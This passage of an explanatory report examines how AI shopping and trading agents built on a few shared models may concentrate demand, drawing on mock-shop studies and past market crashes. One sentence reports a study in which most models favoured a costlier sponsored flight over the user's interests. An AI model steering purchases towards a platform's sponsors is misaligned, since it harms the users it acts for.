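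Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only weakened Gemini's preference for the top row. The agents also still preferred certain positions when they read a plain text list instead of a screenshot.

### When a steady preference becomes a surge

A surge starts when something changes for all the agents at once. If 60% of agents buy the same stapler every day, its competitors lose sales, but its maker can predict the orders and stock up. But suppose 10,000 agents a day buy a stapler from one shop, with a third of them running on each of the three AI models. A stapler with a 10% share sells 1,000 a day. If the shop gives it the "Overall Pick" label, sales rise to about 2,900 a day, and the seller may run out before it can restock.

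A new version of a model can have a similar effect. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash while Allouah and colleagues were working on their study, so they repeated some of the trials with the same products and prices. The most frequently chosen office lamp changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the most frequently chosen toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. A Fitbit watch and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points of market share. Sellers have no control over when Google updates a model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which were not updated, showed no significant change in their choices between August and September 2025.

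One seller can also start a surge by rewriting a product's title. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 improve a mousepad's title, the mousepad's share rose by 21.8 percentage points among agents running on GPT-4.1, but by only 5.3 points among those on Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 points among those on Gemini. The gain on GPT-4.1 was unusually large, as most rewrites had no significant effect.

The company that runs the agents might also redirect them. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports that researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington found that 15 of 23 models favored a costlier sponsored flight in over half of cases. In the mock shop, by contrast, a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product. The difference may arise because the flight study set the user's interests against the platform's. If agents favor sponsors,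 a platform that signs up a new one could shift many users' purchases on the same day.

### Newer models and missing sales data

In a later poster on the mock shop, the researchers show results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again found that the models made different choices and that a few sellers might get most of the demand.

Recommendations of business software follow a similar pattern. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) compares two OpenAI models by asking each for a product in six different ways. For a sandbox, an isolated place to run code, GPT-5.6 Sol put Modal first every time, while GPT-6 Astra put E2B first every time. A company that moved its agents from Sol to Astra might switch supplier without anyone deciding to. Latent Space also found that in 28 of 161 product categories, every frontier model it surveyed had the same dominant first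 choice, so using a mix of models wouldn't spread demand in those categories.

These are recommendations, but some agents act on them directly. Amplifying points out in a study of Claude Code that a developer who asks the agent to "add a database" gets one installed and configured, so its choice is usually final.

Sales data from real shops can't yet show how much agents concentrate demand. Adobe found that visitors who reached US retail sites through AI services were 60% more likely to buy than other visitors, according to Webscale's *AI traffic converts 60 percent better. You barely get any* (2026). But that figure includes people who did their own buying, and it doesn't show whether the visitors chose the same products. A better test would compare what agents on one model bought just before and after an update.

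### The first offer to arrive

Agents may also favor whichever seller answers first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), nearly all of them at Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. One customer, for example, wanted crispy flautas from a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had instructions to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. It searched a directory, messaged restaurants about prices and amenities, received offers from their agents and paid for one.

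The agents mostly took the first offer they received. They chose it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast sellers, but the smallest gap they found was about 4.5-fold. In that case, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

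Order in the search results mattered much less. When the directory listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Position may have mattered less here because these agents could contact several businesses before buying, while agents in the mock shop had to buy straight from the page. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

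This experiment can't show whether agents would overload a restaurant, because the researchers gave customers different orders so that an offer tailored to one wouldn't satisfy another. If many customers wanted the same meal, the fastest restaurant to reply would probably get most of the orders. A human owner would then get busy and reply more slowly, so other restaurants could win some orders. An automated seller that wasn't connected to its kitchen could keep sending offers within a second while the kitchen fell an hour behind.

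### Three sellers and 90,000 agents

A price cut can attract nearly all the agents at once when sellers offer the same product. In one of the mock-shop tests, the eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the cheaper one in 0.5% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1% and GPT-4.1 in 9.3%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed in 63.7%. In such tests, models that failed sometimes overlooked the lower price or treated it as a mistake. These errors cost users money, but they also reduce the surge in orders to the cheapest seller.

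Suppose 90,000 agents each order the same item every day from one of three sellers. Each seller can deliver 40,000 orders a day, so together they can fill every order. The agents always order from the cheapest seller. Overnight, a seller that received more than 40,000 orders raises its price by 20 cents, and a seller that received fewer than 20,000 lowers its price by 10 cents. On the first day, seller A has just cut its price to $9.90.

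| Day | Seller A | Seller B | Seller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.90, 90,000 orders | $10.00, no orders | $10.10, no orders |
| 2 | $10.10, no orders | $9.90, 90,000 orders | $10.00, no orders |
| 3 | $10.00, no orders | $10.10, no orders | $9.90, 90,000 orders |
| 4 | $9.90, 90,000 orders | $10.00, no orders | $10.10, no orders |

By day 4 the prices are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle. Each seller averages 30,000 orders a day, three quarters of its capacity, yet 50,000 of every 90,000 orders arrive late. Each seller's pricing rule is sensible by itself, but the cycle continues because every agent reacts to the new prices at the same time.

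Now suppose each agent has a regular seller and a *switching threshold*, the minimum saving for which it will change sellers. Each seller starts with 30,000 regular customers, whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents. On day 1, B's customers could save 10 cents by moving to A, and a fifth of them (6,000) do. C's customers could save 20 cents, and two fifths of them (12,000) move. A receives 48,000 orders, B 24,000 and C 18,000, so only 8,000 orders are late.

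Overnight, A raises its price to $10.10 and C lowers its price to $10.00, matching B's. The 18,000 agents with thresholds below 10 cents, all buying from A by now, switch to B and C in equal numbers. That gives A 30,000 orders, B 33,000 and C 27,000. No seller has a reason to change its price again, and no agent has a reason to switch.

More generally, if the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and T cents, with T at least 20, the number of orders A receives on the first day is

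30,000 + 900,000/T

With thresholds of up to 90 cents, A receives exactly 40,000 orders and can deliver them all on time.

But the thresholds have to differ. If every agent's threshold is 15 cents, all of C's customers move to A on day 1 and none of B's do. The imbalance then grows as the sellers adjust their prices, and on day 5 all 90,000 agents order from B.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) suggests how large real thresholds might be. When headphones cost the same, every model nearly always chose the pair at the top of the list. For the more price-sensitive models, that position was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so a slightly larger discount on a pair further down would change their choice. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for the small models Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B. A market with several models would therefore have a range of thresholds, but many copies of one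 model could all switch at about the same discount.

The cycle also depends on the sellers offering the same item. When the products in the mock shop differed, a 10% price cut increased a 10% share to only about 12%.

### Whether users' own preferences spread the demand

The mock shop's agents all worked for the same imaginary shopper, who had no stated tastes. Real users have different budgets and habits, and agents that know about them may choose differently even when they run on the same model. ChatGPT's shopping research feature, launched in November 2025, ran on a single version of GPT-5 mini trained for shopping. But it asked each user questions and drew on what ChatGPT remembered about them, according to TLDR AI's *Opus 4.5, ChatGPT shopping research, building AI-native eng team* (2025).

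*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) supports this view with a mathematical model. Three firms sell products of different quality, and an agent picks the best combination of quality and price for each buyer. All three firms make sales at the resulting prices. The agent buys nothing for people who would pay very little, and as willingness to pay rises, it chooses the products of firms C, B and A in turn. A small price cut here would attract only buyers who were already close to choosing that product, so these buyers act like agents with low switching thresholds. However, the model assumes that the agent knows how much each product is worth to each buyer.

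Real agents know their users' preferences only roughly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.4 were given information about a person's preferences and made the same choice as that person 71–74% of the time. Results with Claude Opus 4.5 were similar. If copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes in the remaining choices, users with different tastes could still end up with the same product.

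A short description of the user may add very little variety to agents' choices. *MatrAIx* (2026) gave AI agents a range of personas and asked how they would respond to a price. With GPT-5.5, 98.3% of the personas said they would hesitate to buy, compared with 27% of the same personas with Claude Opus 4.8. Describing a persona as cost-sensitive or as preferring premium products made no detectable difference with any of the models. With Opus, the cost-sensitive personas were the least likely to hesitate. These were survey answers rather than purchases, and a real purchase history contains much more detail than a persona.

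Users' instructions can also make agents more alike, because many people want the same thing. When Allouah and colleagues told their agents to prioritize price, a 10% price cut raised a 10% share to 17% with Claude Sonnet 4, 18% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23% with GPT-4.1. Without that instruction, the share rose to about 12%. If most users ask for the cheapest option, personalization could bring the market closer to the three-seller cycle.

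Human shoppers also converge on the same products. They favor products near the top of the page and ones the shop endorses, and Allouah and colleagues note that the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to estimates for people. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on AI shoppers, suggests that agents' demand may be more uniform than people's. However, part of its evidence is the mock-shop experiment, which had no human participants for comparison.

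*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compares AI agents with human shoppers, using 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and data on real shoppers. The agents looked through more listings than people did, and a low rank did less to reduce a listing's chance of being seen. This could help lesser-known sellers and spread demand more widely. But when many sellers offer the same item, agents that search more thoroughly are more likely to find the same lowest price. Agents that check prices every hour could then all place their orders within the hour, while people would find that price at different times over days or weeks.

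## Automated selling in the markets of 1987, 2007 and 2010

In the example with three sellers and 90,000 agents, the sellers changed their prices overnight. On a financial exchange, a large sale can lower the price within a second, and the lower price can be the signal that makes the next program sell. Automated selling played a part in three US market crashes long before people used language models to handle money. In October 1987, many investors followed the same kind of formula. In August 2007, funds that had chosen their shares separately owned many of the same ones. In May 2010, one large automated sell order went to trading programs that could hold very little of it.

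### October 1987: a formula that sells as prices fall

Portfolio insurance is a way to limit losses on shares by selling some of them as the market falls and buying them back as it rises. In a simple version, the investor picks a floor for the value of the portfolio and keeps a multiple, m, of whatever lies above the floor in shares:

shares held = m × (portfolio value − floor)

An investor with a $100 million portfolio, a floor of $80 million and m = 3 holds $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the portfolio is worth $94 million and the formula allows only $42 million in shares. The investor still has $54 million in shares, so the formula requires a sale of $12 million, whether or not anyone wants to buy. In general, as Kohli shows, the sale is (m − 1) times the loss on the shares, here twice $6 million.

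By October 1987, investors were managing $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way, according to Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, whose author worked for the commission that investigated the crash. That was only about 2% of the US stock market, but with m = 3, a 10% fall in share prices would call for $12 billion to $18 billion of sales.

The 1987 fall began when news of a larger-than-expected US trade deficit pushed up interest rates and a proposed tax law lowered the share prices of takeover targets. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, found that this first decline set off sales by portfolio insurers and by mutual funds whose customers wanted their money back. Other institutions then sold because they expected the insurers to sell more. Those sales lowered prices further, and the insurers' formulas then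 required them to sell again.

Portfolio insurers sold shares and index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a share index. When futures became cheaper than the shares, arbitrageurs (traders who profit from such gaps) bought the futures and sold the shares. This spread the selling pressure from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York.

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. On the two worst days of the 1929 crash, it had fallen by 12.8% and 11.7%. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares that Monday, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". The insurers' strategies relied on the market being able to absorb their sales, which it could do for a few investors but not when all the insurers needed to sell at once.

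Investigators disagreed about how much of the fall this explains. According to the Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), perhaps the most widely held view was the cascade theory, in which insurance and arbitrage turned a moderate decline into a crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates futures, rejected this theory. It argued that the theory described at most a brief, technical realignment of futures and share prices, and that a change in the market's general level caused the realignment, not the reverse. The CFTC's *Summary of Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) attributes the crash to an unprecedented change in investors' perceptions.

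The task force found it significant that shares lost $1 trillion of value in four trading days while only 3% of them changed hands. That also fits the CFTC's view, since prices can fall without much trading if everyone decides that shares are worth less. The slow recovery supports that view too. A fall caused only by hurried selling should soon reverse, but the Dow did not regain its October 16 level until 1989. However, the CFTC's argument doesn't explain why so much of the fall came in a single day. Most plausibly, investors had reasons to value shares less, and the formulas made the decline much faster and probably deeper.

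The Federal Reserve helped stop the 1987 crash. A clearinghouse or large broker might have failed, and fear of this had led some market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) to cut back their trading. On October 20, the Fed announced that it would supply the financial system with money. The New York Fed also phoned large banks and encouraged them to keep lending, according to *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash*. No significant bank runs followed, and the economy did not enter a recession.

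### August 2007: separate funds with the same shares

A market-neutral fund buys some shares and *shorts* an equal value of others, meaning it sells borrowed shares and buys them back later. If the whole market falls, the gains on the shorted shares should cancel the losses on the others. In the week of August 6, 2007, funds that used computer models to choose both sets of shares lost unprecedented amounts, although the US market rose that Tuesday and Wednesday.

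The funds kept their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and shorted those that had done best. They also calculated the results with 8:1 leverage, which means $4 of shares bought and $4 shorted for every dollar of the fund's own money. The last column shows the value of $100 invested in the leveraged version.

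| Date | Without leverage | With 8:1 leverage | Value of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95 |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | $85 |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | $75 |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | $93 |

A fund that kept all its positions would have been down about 7% by Friday evening. One that halved them after Thursday's loss would have been down 16%, and one that sold everything would have been down 25%. Many real funds cut their positions before Friday.

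Khandani and Lo think that the owner of at least one large portfolio had to sell quickly, perhaps because it had lost money on mortgages and lenders were demanding more collateral. It sold the shares it owned and bought back the ones it had shorted, which caused losses at every fund with similar positions. As those funds reached their own loss limits, they made the same trades and caused further losses at other funds. This was not herding in the strict sense, because each fund's signal to sell was its own loss and no fund needed to see or copy another's orders.

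The funds held similar shares because they had searched the same historical data for the same patterns, often using the same commercial risk models. Growing competition had also made the strategy less profitable. Without leverage, the simulated version earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007, so a fund would have needed to raise its leverage from 2:1 to almost 9:1 to earn as much. When a crisis hit bond funds in August 1998, the same strategy showed little or no disturbance. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms then ran both kinds of fund, and that the share strategies involved less money and less borrowing. Similar models alone were therefore probably not enough to cause a crash.

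This account rests on indirect evidence, and Khandani and Lo call it tentative, but Friday's rebound is hard to explain if the shares' underlying value had changed. In a later paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to time the forced sales more closely. They point to a short burst on August 1 and a longer one on Monday, August 6, from the opening until 1 p.m. The simulated strategy made money that Monday, so anyone who checked only daily results would have missed the start. They also conclude that some market makers withdrew capital starting on August 8, which left fewer buyers for later sellers.

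Nobody halted trading to stop these losses. The selling ended either because the funds had cut their positions as much as they needed to, or because other investors noticed the bargains. A market-wide circuit breaker would not have helped on the Tuesday or Wednesday, when the index was up.

### May 6, 2010, minute by minute

The fastest of the three crashes began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The table is based on *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (2010).

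| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | An investment firm's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls by 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade 27,000 contracts, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
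| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 offers to buy E-minis had shrunk by more than half since the morning. The seller was Waddell & Reed, as officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010). Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 in an earlier sale by the firm had taken more than five hours.

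High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably the first buyers. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon sold again, often to each other. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. All 27,000 counted as volume, so the 9% rule required the sale of about 2,400 more contracts, although hardly any new buyers had appeared.

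In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the exchange's records of every trade to measure how much these firms could absorb. The 16 high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, or 6,000 including those held by slower market makers. In the 13 minutes from 2:32, longer-term investors sold 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. Arbitrageurs took up much of the difference by buying E-minis and selling shares in New York, which spread the fall to the stock market, as in 1987.

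The exchange's software triggered the five-second pause automatically, as it does when a chain of waiting orders is about to push the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed. Waddell & Reed's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 while the price was rising.

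Trading in individual shares then broke down. Many firms' systems had their own pauses, which stopped them from trading after a sharp price move. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed the buyers while orders to sell kept arriving. Some of these orders came from ordinary investors who had told their brokers to sell if a share fell below a set price. With no serious offers to buy left, the sell orders matched placeholder quotes that market makers never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 within four minutes, according to another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash.

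### The dispute over the cause of the 2010 crash

Waddell & Reed said that it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Its order was only 1.3% of the day's volume, but volume is a misleading measure when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The order was very large compared with the 6,000 contracts that the fast traders and market makers were willing to hold.

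High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' buying and price movements was the same during the crash as on the three days before, so they did not panic or change their strategy. This indicates that they did not start the crash, but they may have made it worse. They normally held small positions and sold quickly, and their sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with a further drop in price.

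In 2015 the US government added a third suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders expect prices to fall. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing. Aldrich and colleagues examined every change in the E-mini's list of waiting orders and found that imbalances as far from the current price as Sarao's orders had almost no effect on later prices. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and they find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data, but they can't rule out that some firm's program reacted to his orders.

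A third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, offers evidence that arbitrage between the futures and stock markets broke down. A large seller in Chicago then had to rely on the buyers there, even though there might have been more in New York. This would help explain why an order that the market might normally have absorbed did so much damage. Nobody can rerun the afternoon with one of these causes removed, so their relative weight will probably remain uncertain.

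### Trading pauses and price bands

The task force of 1988 recommended circuit breakers, and US exchanges now halt all share trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20%, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. In 2010 the market did not fall far enough to reach the market-wide thresholds then in force, so within weeks regulators added a breaker for individual shares. It stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five.

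A trading pause can work because programs can sell within milliseconds of a fall, while potential buyers first want to know whether there is bad news or a faulty data feed. The pause makes sellers wait while buyers check. If the news is bad, the price will fall again afterwards.

The E-mini's recovery right after the five-second pause is the best-known evidence that pauses help. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that at nearly the same moment, traders became able to tell old prices from new ones. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the crash began, and once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late. The labels may have brought buyers back, with or without the pause. Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary, and the regulators did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

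A *price band* blocks trades outside a set range and lets trading continue inside it. The regulators' report raised price bands as a possible improvement, and US exchanges began to use them in 2013. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the last five minutes. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

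With a 5% band around $40, nobody could have sold Accenture below $38. But a band doesn't supply buyers, and sellers who can't trade have to wait. On August 24, 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower, the bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held shares that had themselves stopped trading, so nobody could work out what the funds were worth, and some arbitrageurs stayed away.

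### The rush before a halt

The prospect of a halt can also give people a reason to sell. Suppose the market is down 5%, and trading will stop for the day if the fall reaches 7%. Someone who needs cash this week, or who expects worse news overnight, has to sell before then. Each sale pushes prices closer to the limit and makes the next person's decision more urgent. The circuit breaker has then created the conditions for a run, which economists call the magnet effect.

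China introduced a breaker of this kind on its first trading day of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market until the next day. On January 4 the index was down 5% in the early afternoon, and it had fallen 7% within about seven minutes of trading resuming. On January 7 it fell 5% in the first 15 minutes and reached the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, acknowledging that the mechanism had drawn prices towards the limit.

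The speed of the fall over those last two percentage points suggests a rush, but investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The thresholds were also very close together for such a volatile market.

The US thresholds are further apart. A 7% fall in the index halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall triggers a second halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. In March 2020 the S&P 500 triggered the first halt on four days but never fell 13% in a day while the market was open. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though its members were partly reviewing their own system.

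The length of the halt also matters. Hardly anyone would rush to sell ahead of a five-second pause like the one in 2010, but a halt that could last until the next day gives traders a reason to sell before it starts. The drawback of a five-second pause is that programs have time to react but people have almost none.

### Frequent batch auctions

Exchanges normally handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this makes traders compete on speed. Suppose futures rise in Chicago while a market maker in New York is still offering shares at the old price. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, and other fast traders try to buy the shares first. If nine of them are just as quick, the market maker wins only one race in ten. To cover the losses, it has to charge everyone more for trading.

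Traders keep competing on speed because whoever acts first on a price gap can still profit from it. Budish and colleagues looked at price gaps between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per gap barely changed. Kirilenko and colleagues found a related pattern in the days before the 2010 crash. When high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in one second, prices tended to rise in the next.

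In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. Being 0.1 milliseconds faster than a rival helps a trader little, because it matters only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, or one time in a thousand. Otherwise, the market maker can cancel its old offer before the auction. Even if it doesn't, all the fast traders want the same shares and have to outbid each other, which moves the price to its new level.

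Batching would suit delegated agents that read the same headline, because it ends the race over milliseconds. An agent 5 milliseconds slower than another would still be in the same auction, and get the same price, 19 times out of 20. Users would lose nothing noticeable by waiting. But batching does little about a rush that lasts for minutes, because each agent still has a reason to sell in this auction instead of one a minute later if it expects the price to keep falling.

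Batching orders doesn't bring in buyers either. If investors want to sell 80,000 contracts and buy 50,000, as they did in 2010, the price has to fall until others buy the remaining 30,000. The sellers in each batch would at least get the same price, so the last of them wouldn't have to sell for a penny. An exchange that makes this change on its own also risks losing customers to rivals, and may lose the money it earns from selling fast connections.

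### From a few firms to millions of households

The sellers in all three crashes were large institutions, and in 2007 they had also borrowed heavily. Most households buy shares with their own savings, so no lender can force them to sell after a bad day. If their agents had held the 2007 portfolios without borrowing, they could have waited until Friday and lost very little. But a user can cause the same kind of forced sale with a single instruction, such as "sell if I'm down 10%". The ordinary investors whose shares sold for a penny in 2010 had given their brokers orders like this.

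Small accounts can also add up to a large order. A million agents that each sell $4,100 of shares would match Waddell & Reed's sale. In 1987 and 2010 investigators could trace much of the selling to a few firms, and one firm could have prevented a large part of it by selling more slowly. No single household could do that, because the pace of the combined selling would depend on settings the agents share.

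Kohli tested some of those settings in the simulation of investment agents. The combination of varied risk limits, sales spread over several days and a cap on the agents' share of trading reduced the damage in the worst 1% of five-day periods by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the rapid fall of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, but not the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the lowest point.

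Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, much as portfolio insurers and Waddell & Reed's program did. An agent built on a language model may instead reconsider each time the price falls, and it could decide that the shares are now cheap. Researchers have begun to test in simulated markets whether copies of one model would then buy together, sell together or disagree.

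## Language-model traders in simulated markets

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe. They model a run in which many investors each choose whether to run (sell or withdraw money) or stay. Running pays nothing. Staying costs c, the expense of holding the position, and pays b if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds θ, the system's resilience.

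Each investor has slightly different, imperfect information about θ. Someone on the borderline has no idea how many others will run, so any share from none to all seems equally likely. The chance that the share stays below θ is then θ itself, and staying earns bθ − c on average. The investor is indifferent when this is zero, which gives the threshold

θ* = c/b

If staying costs 40 cents and pays a dollar when nothing goes wrong, a crisis occurs whenever the system couldn't survive losing 40% of its investors.

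Better information doesn't move this threshold, but it makes the outcome more extreme. Investors with vague information misjudge θ in both directions, so some run from a sound system and others stay in a weak one. Agents with precise information would nearly all stay when θ is just above the threshold and nearly all run when it is just below. Shared information adds another danger because, if everyone relies on the same public news, it makes sense for each agent to do what the others do, and one headline could lead them all to run.

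Speed does move the threshold. Suppose people who try to run get out in time with probability p, while AI agents, a fraction μ of all investors, always do. Failed attempts take no money out, so a crowd of people drains the system less than a crowd of agents. The threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [μ + (1 − μ)p]

With c/b = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the share of investors who leave is 0.2 if all investors are people and 0.4 if all are AI agents. A system that can survive losing a quarter of its investors is therefore safe only if agents make up no more than a quarter of them.

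Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI trading to make markets calmer on ordinary days but extreme moves worse. They want central banks to commit in advance to emergency support that starts automatically once prices fall by a certain amount, because agents that expect this support have no reason to bet on a deeper fall. They are less hopeful about circuit breakers, which AI might anticipate and trade around. But their model can't test its assumptions that AI agents have sharper information, share their sources and act faster.

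In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, on June 30, 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents responding similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" (Breeden, 2026). She added that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She raised the possibility of kill switches that could stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. According to Seers (2026) of Reuters, the speech signaled a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

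The Bank of England is also helping to build a simulated market to study such behavior. *Project Logos* (2026), an announcement from the Bank for International Settlements, says it will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones that run on language models. The project started only in June 2026, and most of the evidence so far comes from smaller experiments.

### Whether models copy other traders

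Hansen and Lee (2025), both of the Federal Reserve System, tested whether language models herd in the strict sense of following others against their own information. Their paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeats an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London, using four language models in place of the people.

The traders buy and sell an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. They take turns, and everyone can see the earlier trades. Each trader also gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing it, the trader must say what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader that would buy after the good signal and sell after the bad one is using its own information. One that would make the same trade either way is in an *information cascade*, and it is herding if most earlier traders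 also made that trade.

In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects each trade, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other, the price adjusts slowly, and following the crowd can be profitable.

| | Price adjusts fully | Price adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who used their own signal | 46% | 51% |
| Language models that used their own signal | 61% | 97% |
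| Professionals in a trading cascade | 19% | 12% |
| Language models in a trading cascade | 9% | 0% |

In the few cascades that occurred, the models traded against the crowd. Most of their other decisions in the first version were cautious rather than wrong. They followed one of the two signals and stayed out of the market on the other.

The models avoided herding mainly because they ignored what other traders had done, even when it was useful. In a later presentation under the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) give an example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four of the six previous traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would sell after a bad one. It based those figures only on the signal. With the earlier trades included, the asset was worth 83 even after a bad signal, so Claude should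 have bought either way.

This restraint may not last in commercial use, because a firm that wants its agents to make money has a reason to tell them when herding would be profitable. When Hansen and Lee gave the models this advice, the models made the same trade regardless of their signal in 59% of decisions, and their average expected profit roughly quadrupled.

The experiment is weak evidence on whether copies of one model would act alike, because every trader gets a separate signal. Suppose the asset is worth 0 and each of 100 agents follows its own signal. About 70 get the bad signal and sell, while about 30 get the good one and buy. If all 100 read one shared signal instead, they all sell or all buy, without copying one another. In the version with slow prices, three of the four models used their own signal every time. Copies of each model followed the same rule and traded differently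 only because their signals differed.

Hansen and Lee say they are not studying model monoculture, but their presentation suggests that AI's reliance on private information could make market reactions more varied. That would require agents to have private information, and many delegated agents will mostly read public news.

The models also had quirks that copies would probably share. When the researchers used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, the models got both trades backwards in 25% of decisions. That figure is an average over four models, so one of them could have been wrong every time.

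*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that in experimental markets, language models kept prices closer to the asset's underlying value than people do and didn't produce large bubbles. But their strategies varied less than people's. Traders with similar, sensible strategies can keep prices steady as long as what they read is accurate.

Models that ignore other traders' orders may still follow an analyst everyone reads. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, discusses Hansen and Lee's result alongside a study in which models copied analyst ratings in their prompts, and concludes that the evidence on herding is mixed. The two results are compatible if models treat a rating as information about the company but infer nothing from a list of trades.

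### When every trader reads the same commentary

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) directly measured how similarly seven language models trade. They gave each model the same 64 descriptions of a market and recorded how much it would buy or sell. The descriptions varied in how far the price was from the share's estimated value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views.

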